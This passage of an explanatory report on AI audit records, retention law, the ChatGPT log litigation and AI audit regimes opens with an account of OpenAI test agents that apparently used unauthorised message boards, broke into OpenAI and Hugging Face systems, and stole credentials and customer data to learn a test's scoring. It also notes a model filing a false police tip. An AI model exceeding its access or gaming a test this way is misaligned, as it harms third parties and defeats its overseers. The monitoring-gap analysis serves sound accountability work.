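OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The seven agreed questions also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had responded.

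OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version.

Critics objected to calling this an independent investigation, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR concedes that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But it stands by its conclusions, and says OpenAI answered questions openly and shared more data on request. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where noted.

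That statement reasonably addresses redaction, since readers can see roughly where material is missing, but it doesn't address the scope. METR can vouch for its account of one week in July. It had almost no evidence about the previous two months, when OpenAI had its best chances to step in.

### What Hugging Face could see from outside

Hugging Face compiled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a forensic timeline published on 27 July, without access to OpenAI's transcripts. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the timeline's summary, which describes about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents had used someone else's computer as a base and left logs there. Hugging Face recovered some of these logs while fighting off the attack and matched them with its own server logs.

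Hugging Face also used AI to read the logs. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an openly available model, GLM-5.2, did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recorded actions had failed, so much of the work was finding the ones that mattered.

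The two investigations could answer different questions:

| Question | Hugging Face | METR |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | From 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (UTC), for the actions it recovered | Estimated times, usually within a minute |
| How many agents took part? | Described as a single agent or agent system | About 700 |
| Which models were behind it? | Unknown until OpenAI came forward | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
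| What was the aim? | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
| What did the agents reach? | Internal systems, credentials and five customer datasets | Relied partly on the two companies' accounts |
| How complete is the record? | No estimate in the summary | A bit over 90% of message-board activity |

Hugging Face inferred the agents' aim from their actions, while METR could read what the agents wrote about it. Many agents already believed that their task had no legitimate solution, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them. Access to the agents' reasoning didn't produce full agreement, however, and OpenAI still names looking up solutions online as a primary cause.

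Neither company's records showed the other's part in the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies made the connection. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. By luck, the stolen credentials served as the kind of shared identifier that companies would pass on deliberately under the agent-logging drafts.

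Hugging Face then asked for the agents' full execution traces. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July.

### Were the records missing or unread?

OpenAI's technical report lists several occasions on which the company had evidence of a problem:

| Date | What OpenAI had on record | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance |
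| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken over an internal service with administrator rights | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents wrote about the attack in their reasoning as they carried it out | OpenAI noticed nothing until a separate alert on 19 July |

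The evidence was mostly there. In the first three cases, people had looked at it but either judged it harmless or didn't get it to someone who would have understood it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The fourth case is closer to a simple failure to read the records. The agents hid little from people. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI searched this reasoning after the event. Its technical report argues that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident, but these tests ran without them. The claim is plausible, although it is much easier to say what a monitor should have caught once you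 know what to look for.

Some records were missing. The repair in early July cleared the message board, and METR saw only one transcript from before then. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, so the earlier messages may survive, but METR did not examine them. Restarts also erased records of some stretches of activity, and those records are probably permanently lost.

Hugging Face seems to have had a milder version of the same problem. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day.

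Anthropic's October 2026 review of unintended actions by its models on real websites describes another long delay. One model submitted a false tip to the police, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic could still identify the tip, so some record of it must have survived, and the delay looks like a failure to check records rather than to keep them.

### Which records would have changed the inquiries?

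Each inquiry left questions that a fairly simple record could have answered:

| Inquiry | Record that would have helped | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| METR | An exact time for every action | METR could have ordered events within the same minute and skipped the reconstruction |
| METR | A numbered list of every agent run, with the reason it ended | METR would have known on the first day how many transcripts it lacked, and why a large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July |
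| METR | The run's identifier on every message | The investigators could have looked up each author directly |
| METR | A second log of commands, kept out of the agents' reach | Falsified entries would have shown up as mismatches |
| Hugging Face | A searchable list, at OpenAI, of the outside services and credentials that agents used | OpenAI could have checked for a match on 16 July, four days earlier |
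| OpenAI's response | A decision record for each alert, linked to earlier alerts | Responders on 5 July would have had the reports from May and June in front of them |
| Anthropic | A list of everything its models submitted to outside websites, with a deadline for review | Somebody could have found the false tip within days |

An operator's own list of its test agents' connections is more reliable than a label on their internet traffic, provided the agents can't edit the list. A label with the operator's name would tell a victim whom to call, but it would probably get lost if the agents escaped their test environment and sent their traffic through other people's computers, as these did.

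The first four records would have saved METR much time and doubt, but they would not have helped Hugging Face, because they are useful only once an investigation has begun. The decision record is the one most likely to have prevented harm. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff in effect accepted a risk. In the scheme Ojewale and colleagues propose, this would be a RiskWaiver, with a named person, reasons and an expiry date. If the waiver had expired after a week, somebody would have had to look at the message board again before the tests resumed on 7 July. They might still have judged it harmless, but by then they would have known about the takeover that began on 26 June, which responders discovered on 5 July.

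## How long should records be kept, and who may see them?

The transcripts METR read at OpenAI came from test agents, which have no privacy to protect. BankGPT's transcripts would contain customers' incomes, debts and perhaps details of their divorces. An investigator would like the bank to keep full transcripts for years, because nobody knows in advance which conversation will lead to a complaint, but many customers would rather the bank deleted them. The bank also has reasons to keep little, since a thief can't steal a deleted transcript and a court can't order the bank to produce one. Its model provider may also object to outsiders reading system prompts or raw reasoning, which could help a competitor copy the product.

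Ojewale and colleagues favour metadata (facts about an exchange, such as its time and the model version) over the text of the exchange. They warn that audit logs shouldn't legitimise surveillance of workers or users. They also want the audit trail to record the organisation's retention policy, which would help a reviewer tell whether a missing transcript expired on schedule or somebody removed it.

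### What data-protection law asks

Two principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) directly affect logs. Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is needed for its purpose. Storage limitation allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires.

Neither principle gives a number of days, so the bank has to name a purpose and work out the period from it. The chance that a record might be useful one day is not enough. Investigating complaints about mortgage advice would justify keeping records of that advice for as long as complaints tend to arrive, but it probably wouldn't justify keeping a chat about opening hours. Records must also be "adequate", so a log with too little detail to serve its purpose falls short too.

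Customers have the right to ask the bank to erase their data, but the bank can keep what it needs for legal claims. It can also keep what another law requires it to keep, such as a high-risk system's logs during the AI Act's six-month minimum.

### What providers keep

AI companies' published terms differed widely in late 2025. They change often, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the terms that applied at the time.

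| Service | Retention under the provider's terms, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Claude, consumer accounts | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read |
| OpenAI's interface for business software | Up to 30 days by default; nothing under a zero-retention contract |

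Under a zero-retention contract, the provider answers each request without storing the prompt or the reply. This suits a bank's privacy officer, but it leaves no copy outside the bank's control. The provider's bill can still be used to confirm how many requests the bank sent, but not what they contained. In the mortgage case, the customer complained 90 days after the conversation, so a copy kept for 30 days would also have been deleted by then.

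### The fight over ChatGPT logs

A court can override these retention periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work for real users, and the best evidence was in users' conversations.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT outputs. OpenAI complains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that this included chats users had chosen to delete. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright.

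Particle.news' *Judge Ends Broad ChatGPT Log Retention, Keeps Targeted Exceptions in NYT Case* reports that Wang ended the broad order on 9 October and let OpenAI delete new chats from 26 September onwards. OpenAI still had to keep chats from accounts or domains that the Times flagged, and the publishers could still examine what OpenAI had already saved.

The publishers next argued over how much of this they could read. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

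OpenAI (2025) objected to handing over the whole sample. It argued that a conversation about someone's immigration status or trading strategy is still private after OpenAI's software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that shared terms or runs of words with the publishers' articles, and to study the rest using labels assigned by software. It cited an estimate by the publishers and their expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which is 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million.

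Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. Conversations with no copied text could still matter, because OpenAI's fair-use defence depends partly on what else people do with ChatGPT. District Judge Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Stein relied on two safeguards: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, and OpenAI had removed identifying information. The publishers could search the logs but not copy or print irrelevant ones.

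The ruling decides less about privacy than it seems to, because a district judge can overturn this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein as finding that the order was neither. He did not have to decide whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

OpenAI was right that conversations still contain a lot of private information after names are removed. But under its proposal, the publishers would have had to rely on software labels for nearly all the conversations, and labels need to be checked against the text. Reading a few thousand randomly chosen conversations might have been enough to check the labels, with the search used to look for possible copies.

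On 15 January Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work quickly with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). The publishers alleged that OpenAI had obscured newspapers' names and journalists' bylines and had replaced conversation identifiers with hashes, which made the logs harder to search (Particle.news, *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*). A program that removes personal names will tend to remove bylines too, even when the reader is looking for them.

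In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that Wang put off deciding whether to penalise OpenAI.

The publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), made a fuller request for penalties on 9 July. They allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't readily search its training data and chat logs when it had already done so, and that it kept deleting logs after the preservation order. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. No ruling on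 the July request appears to have been published by early December 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which can settle claims without a trial.

Deletion can distort a sample even if nobody intends it to. The publishers argue that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are especially likely to delete the chat. Suppose users have 100 million conversations and delete 10 million. If 0.05% of the deleted conversations and 0.005% of the others reproduce an article, only 4,500 of the 9,500 that did so remain. An auditor who samples the remaining conversations will estimate a rate about half the true one, however large the sample. Auditors should ask how many records the organisation deleted, when, and under what rule.

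### Deleting the text without breaking the trail

Hash chains and transparency logs only work if nobody removes anything, while storage limitation requires removal. The bank can satisfy both by keeping the text out of the trail:

1. Create a random key for each conversation and encrypt the transcript with it.
2. Store the encrypted transcript in one place and the key in another.
3. Enter the metadata in the trail, with a pointer to the encrypted transcript and a hash of it.
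4. When the retention period ends, destroy the key and every copy of it.
5. Add a deletion event to the trail, naming the rule that required it.

Deleting a transcript's encryption key doesn't change any existing record in the trail, so the trail's hashes still match. The encrypted transcript may survive for years on backup tapes, but nobody can read it without the key. To pause deletion for a complaint or a lawsuit, the bank only has to keep the relevant keys.

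The method works only if the bank finds every copy of the key, and it does nothing about a transcript that someone has already decrypted and saved. A dishonest bank can also exploit some common encryption methods to make one file that decrypts to different texts under two keys. Adding a hash of the key to the trail prevents this.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the same separation for AI agents' records, but note that even a hash alone in a transparency log reveals when an interaction took place. The shared trace identifier is a bigger problem, because it lets companies follow one user's activity across services. They suggest encrypting it so that only named auditors can read it, or giving each service a different identifier where services don't need to match records. A company could also replace the list of agents involved so far with an opaque code before passing it to another company, and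 only the first company would know what the code stood for. An auditor of the flight booking would then need that company's help to reconstruct the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz plan to write guidance on redaction and retention but have not yet done so.

### Why a hash does not make data anonymous

Suppose the bank's trail replaces each eight-digit customer number with its SHA-256 hash. Nobody can run the function backwards, but anyone with the trail can hash all 100 million eight-digit numbers and look for matches. At a million hashes a second, this takes 100 seconds and identifies every customer in the trail. Phone numbers, dates of birth and short messages such as "yes" are vulnerable in the same way.

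A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret:

tag = HMAC(K, customer number)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function, and K is a random key of, say, 256 bits. Without K, an attacker can't test a guess. The same customer always gets the same tag, so an auditor can still follow one person through the trail. Whoever holds K can repeat the 100-second attack, so the bank should keep K away from the people who read the trail.

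The tags are still personal data for the bank under the GDPR, which calls such data pseudonymised. Someone without the key K can also link a tag to a person. A neighbour who knows that somebody used the assistant at 19:05 on 10 March can look up the tag for that time and then find that person's other visits. Changing K every month would limit what the neighbour learns, but the auditor would then need the bank's help to follow a customer from one month to the next.

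If a hash is needed only to prove the wording of a single text, a fresh random value for each text works better than a shared key. The bank could hash each answer together with its random value, log the hash, and send the customer the answer and the value. The customer could then prove BankGPT's exact answer even after the bank had deleted its own copy of the text.

### What storage costs

A service that logs 10 million interactions a day at 20 KB each produces 200 GB of records a day, or about 36.5 TB over six months. The table compares the cost of storing these records with the cost for smaller and larger ones, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

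| Record | Size of each | Per day | Six months' worth | Monthly cost of storing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.5 KB | 5 GB | 0.9 TB | $18 |
| Full text of a chat | 20 KB | 200 GB | 36.5 TB | $730 |
| Long agent transcript | 2 MB | 20 TB | 3,650 TB | $73,000 |

Backups would multiply these figures, but a company with 10 million chats a day can afford $730. Cost is a more serious concern for long agent transcripts.

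Searching old records can take more work than storing them. OpenAI told the court that it compresses old conversations, so only limited metadata, such as the creation date, is searchable. It said it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of "The New York Times". The publishers dispute OpenAI's account of what it could search, but the general problem is real. A searchable index would make searches easier, but an index of everyone's private conversations would be a target for theft.

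### What survives without the text

An auditor can answer many questions about BankGPT from metadata and decision records alone:

| Question | Answerable without the text? |
|---|---|
| Which model version and prompt template answered this customer? | Yes |
| Did the approval come before the change? | Yes |
| How many customers used template T8 before the waiver? | Yes |
| Is the customer's saved copy of the answer genuine? | Yes, if the customer also kept the random value |
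| How often do clinicians accept a draft note unchanged? | Yes, if the software recorded the edits as they happened |
| Was the mortgage advice unsuitable? | No |
| Does the assistant reproduce newspaper articles for users? | Only if software checked each answer before deletion |
| Why did an agent drop a spending limit? | Rarely; this usually takes its prompts and reasoning |

Metadata show clearly who was responsible for a system and how many people it reached, but they reveal little about whether it did anything wrong. Labels can help, for instance if software marks every answer that recommends a product before the bank deletes the text. But labels cover only what somebody thought to check for at the time, and nobody can correct a faulty label once the text is gone.

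It makes sense for the bank to keep different records for different lengths of time. It could keep decision records and basic metadata for years, and the full text of conversations for as long as most complaints take to arrive, which it can work out from its complaints history. If nine in ten arrive within a year, 30 days is too short and ten years is hard to justify. A small random sample of full conversations, kept longer under tight access, would let auditors investigate new questions later. A 0.1% sample would hold 10,000 of the 10 million daily conversations in the storage example, which is plenty for estimating how common a problem is, but it would almost certainly miss the conversation behind any particular complaint.

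Metadata should have some protection too. Even without the text of the conversations, a reader can learn a good deal about someone from a record that they consulted a debt adviser's chatbot at three in the morning, six nights in a row.

### Who may read what

Few people need everything in the log. The bank could divide access like this:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Engineers | Metadata, with keyed tags in place of customer numbers |
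| Staff handling a complaint | That customer's transcript, once a second person approves |
| Outside auditor | A redacted random sample, and full transcripts where a case requires them |
| Regulator or court | Whatever the law or an order entitles them to |
| Customer | Their own conversations |

Redaction works best if the software replaces details instead of blanking them out. If "Maria Keane" becomes "Person 1" throughout a transcript, a reader can still follow who said what. The auditor should test the rules on a few hundred transcripts before the bank applies them to millions, and the bank should keep the originals until the audit ends. Agreeing on a list of names to leave unredacted, such as those of newspapers and their journalists, might have avoided some of the trouble with the ChatGPT logs.

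Another option is to let auditors analyse the records without taking them away. The bank would load the data onto an isolated machine, the auditor would search it there, and somebody would check that the results contained no private text before releasing them. For example, News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI proposed giving access to its training data through a "sandbox" of laptops in a single room in San Francisco, and that the publishers' lawyers and experts had to fly across the country to use it.

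Auditors also depend on whoever runs the machine. In November 2024 a change to one of the computers wiped the folder structure on a drive where the Times had stored its searches. The Times accused OpenAI of destroying data. OpenAI blames a change that the Times had requested, and says that no data was lost and the Times only had to rerun the searches. Auditors should be allowed to take away a copy of their own queries and results, after a privacy check. They should also assume that the host can see their searches and infer what they suspect.

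Access of this kind is expensive. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that The Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. BankGPT's customer could not spend that much on a dispute over one mortgage, and would have to rely on a regulator or the bank's own reviewers.

The system should log what everyone with access reads, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend. A useful entry would give the reader's name, the time, the reason, the search and the records it returned. The bank could then spot an employee looking up a neighbour's finances, and an auditor could show that they had read the whole sample and not just the worst cases. The log can't show what a reader photographed or remembered. It needs its own protection because it reveals who is under investigation, and the people whose reading it records should not be able to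 edit it.

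## What rules govern the audit itself?

An audit could still be poor even if the bank has kept a full trail, deposited the trail's hashes with an outside party and let the auditor read everything. The auditor also needs criteria to judge the records against, independence from the bank, a sound way to choose which records to examine, and a form of opinion that readers can interpret.

The choice of criteria can determine the audit's result. The bank's eight records pass if the rule requires approval before every deployment, but fail if it also covers prompt templates.

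Sampling matters nearly as much. If the bank changed its configuration 400 times in a year and eight of the changes had no approval, an auditor who checks 30 changes at random will miss all eight about 53% of the time. The auditor would have to check about 125 to bring that risk below 5%. If the bank's staff picked the 30, nobody can calculate the risk. "We reviewed a sample and found no exceptions" means little unless the auditor also states the sample size and who chose the sample.

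Financial auditors have standard forms of opinion. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states that the accounts comply. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the accounts don't comply. An auditor who lacks enough evidence can qualify the opinion or decline to give one. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, so readers have to work out from each report how much the auditor is vouching for.

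### ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so a company that wants one hires a certification body, which examines documents, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with lighter checks each year.

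ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. The general rules forbid a certification body from selling a client advice on building the management system it will certify.

A certificate attests that the management system met the standard, within a stated scope, when the auditors examined it. It does not attest that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. If the bank held one, its customers could infer that it had a process for approving changes and that an outsider had seen some evidence of people following it, but not that anyone had approved template T8. They should also check the scope, because a certificate for the bank's fraud team would not cover mortgages.

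The standard has a control on event logs that lets the organisation decide at which stages to keep them, as long as it keeps them at least while the system is in use. The logs are useful to a later investigator, but the organisation also decides what they contain. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few evaluation resources cover both how an organisation builds and runs a system and what the system then does. An ISO certificate covers only how the organisation builds and runs the system.

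### What Illinois will require

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A developer that qualifies after that date has 90 days to comply. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires independent audits.

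The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate engrossed, defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The table sets out the audit rules in that version. Law firms' summaries of the signed act agree with the engrossed version on the main duties, though the wording may differ in places.

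| Subject | Rule in the engrossed text | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports | How strict the developer's framework has to be |
| Auditor | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | Who decides that an auditor is competent |
| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; no payment that depends on the result | The developer still picks and pays the auditor |
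| Evidence | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | How many records to examine, and how to choose them |
| Report | Compliance, material deviations, internal controls, methods, staff, conflicts of interest, lead auditor's signature | The level of assurance |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receipt | How much a reader can check after redaction |

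The audit criteria are the weakest part of the rules. The developer must write and follow a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, tests for them and responds. An auditor can report that a company ignored its own threshold, which would be a serious finding, but a company that sets a very high threshold and never reaches it could get a clean report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's duty as examining compliance with the act and the internal controls for it, which is narrower than assessing whether the models are safe.

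The rules on evidence are better than those most outside evaluators have had. The one exception is that the developer, to protect secrets, may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. An auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding a year later. According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. In the engrossed text, that duty covers the report but not the records the auditor relied on, so those records could be discarded before the report is.

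The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the removed text for five years. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general can ask for the report, but their copy may also be redacted.

Federal legislators have circulated a discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Licensing would help make auditors competent, but developers would still hire them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would provide accreditation and funding, because companies currently produce the safety assessments or choose who does.

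### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The city prescribes the exact calculation. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people in each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and in the combinations of these, then divides each rate by the highest one, much as the CV-screening vendor did for applicants with career gaps. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The auditor does not have to test anything beyond those categories, so the audit would have revealed that vendor's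 problem with career gaps only if the gaps were much more common in one category.

The law defined a covered tool much more loosely. The tool had to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules limited to tools whose output is the only factor considered, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters see a score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, and need not explain why to anyone.

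*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the investigators' inability to tell whether an employer with no report was breaking the law, did not use such a tool, or had judged its tool exempt. A missing report shows a violation only if the employer was required to publish one, and here each employer decided whether the requirement applied to it.

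*Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of people working under the law, found that most companies considered their tools exempt, that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know what software rejected them. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 complaints line, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools.

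Bias audits can still be useful, since the few employers that published them gave applicants numbers they would not otherwise have had. But when two groups of officials read the same companies' public pages, their findings differed by a factor of 17, which suggests that either the law's requirements were hard to apply or the first group did not look very carefully. Illinois avoids the worst of the scope problem, because revenue and training compute are easier to establish than whether a recruiter "substantially" relied on a score.

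### Assurance levels

For the companies Illinois intends to cover, the most developed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose paper launched AVERI, an institute for frontier AI auditing. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit supports. Fortune (2026) compares Level 1 to the limited-access outside testing that developers already commission. At Level 4, the evidence would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

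Suppose a developer claims that the model it released is the one it tested for safety. For each level, the last column shows the kind of evidence an auditor might want for that claim.

| Level | Assurance | How the audit works | Possible evidence for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited | A short examination that relies largely on what the company supplies | The developer's test report, and some tests of the public model |
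| 2 | Moderate | Months of work, with internal documents and staff interviews | Release records, approvals, and the hashes of the tested and released files |
| 3 | High | Continuing work with deep access, and much less reliance on the company's word | Unannounced comparisons, by the auditor, of files on live servers |
| 4 | Very high | Constant verification meant to withstand a company that is trying to deceive | Machine attestation from every server, checked against a log with outside witnesses |

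Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 need technology that doesn't fully exist. Attestation of a single server is practical, but an auditor would also have to know that the developer had no other servers.

A single label like "Level 2" for a whole audit could mislead, because a developer might give an auditor excellent access to its security team but almost none to its training records. Auditors would do better to state a level for each claim.

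### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* calls it a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Evaluators wrote these rules for their own work, and Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, also makes the Docent transcript tool.

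*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds many gaps in the independence clauses. The table lists three of them, with the evidence each would need.

| AEF-1 condition | Evidence needed | Gap that Bak-Coleman identifies |
|---|---|---|
| The provider had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator (2.2) | Ownership records, funders, the contract | A competitor of the provider could have control |
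| The evaluator discloses a competitor's equity stake (2.4, item 3) | Shareholder records | Disclosure is enough; nothing rules the arrangement out |
| The evaluator states whether staff also work for the provider or a direct competitor (2.4, item 5) | Signed statements from staff | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers don't count |

The last gap has already come up in practice. During METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist entry for simultaneous employment was correctly marked "No", but METR went beyond the checklist question and disclosed the talks in its own process notes. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

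Another case is Goodfire, an evaluator that OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose this under AEF-1 but could keep assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

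These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders usually can't tell, which is why conflict rules exist. However, many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them. A four-year ban on former employees would disqualify much of the field, and Illinois requires auditors to have access to that expertise. Disclosing recent jobs and keeping anyone who is negotiating with the company off the team would exclude far fewer people.

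*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026, sets out further terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for them to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls on companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. That would help readers more than another disclosure form, because two evaluators with different funders are less likely to overlook the same thing.

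### A worked example: METR on Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are close to what a frontier audit might look like, but they are unpaid or voluntary and have no legal force.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims that nobody intended, was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that the previous report had said "very low". Anthropic breaks the argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

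Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. They call the review relatively lightweight. They could examine Anthropic's reasoning and the results it described, but not the underlying transcripts or logs.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An opinion based on limited capabilities goes out of date quickly, so this one provides very little evidence about models that came after July.

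METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In financial auditing terms, this is closer to limited assurance than to reasonable assurance, and saying that METR "confirmed" low risk overstates its finding.

Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any of it, but removed nothing. However, Anthropic's public risk report leaves out examples that METR had read in the internal version. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check this, but knowing that the omitted examples made the monitoring look weaker is far more useful to them than a note that some material is confidential.

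In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, but found that the report did not adequately support it. A staff survey was too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A pass-or-fail verdict would have left out both the reasons for METR's agreement and the flaws it found in the report.

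The terms of METR's work for Anthropic changed with each engagement in the autumn:

| Published | What METR examined | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
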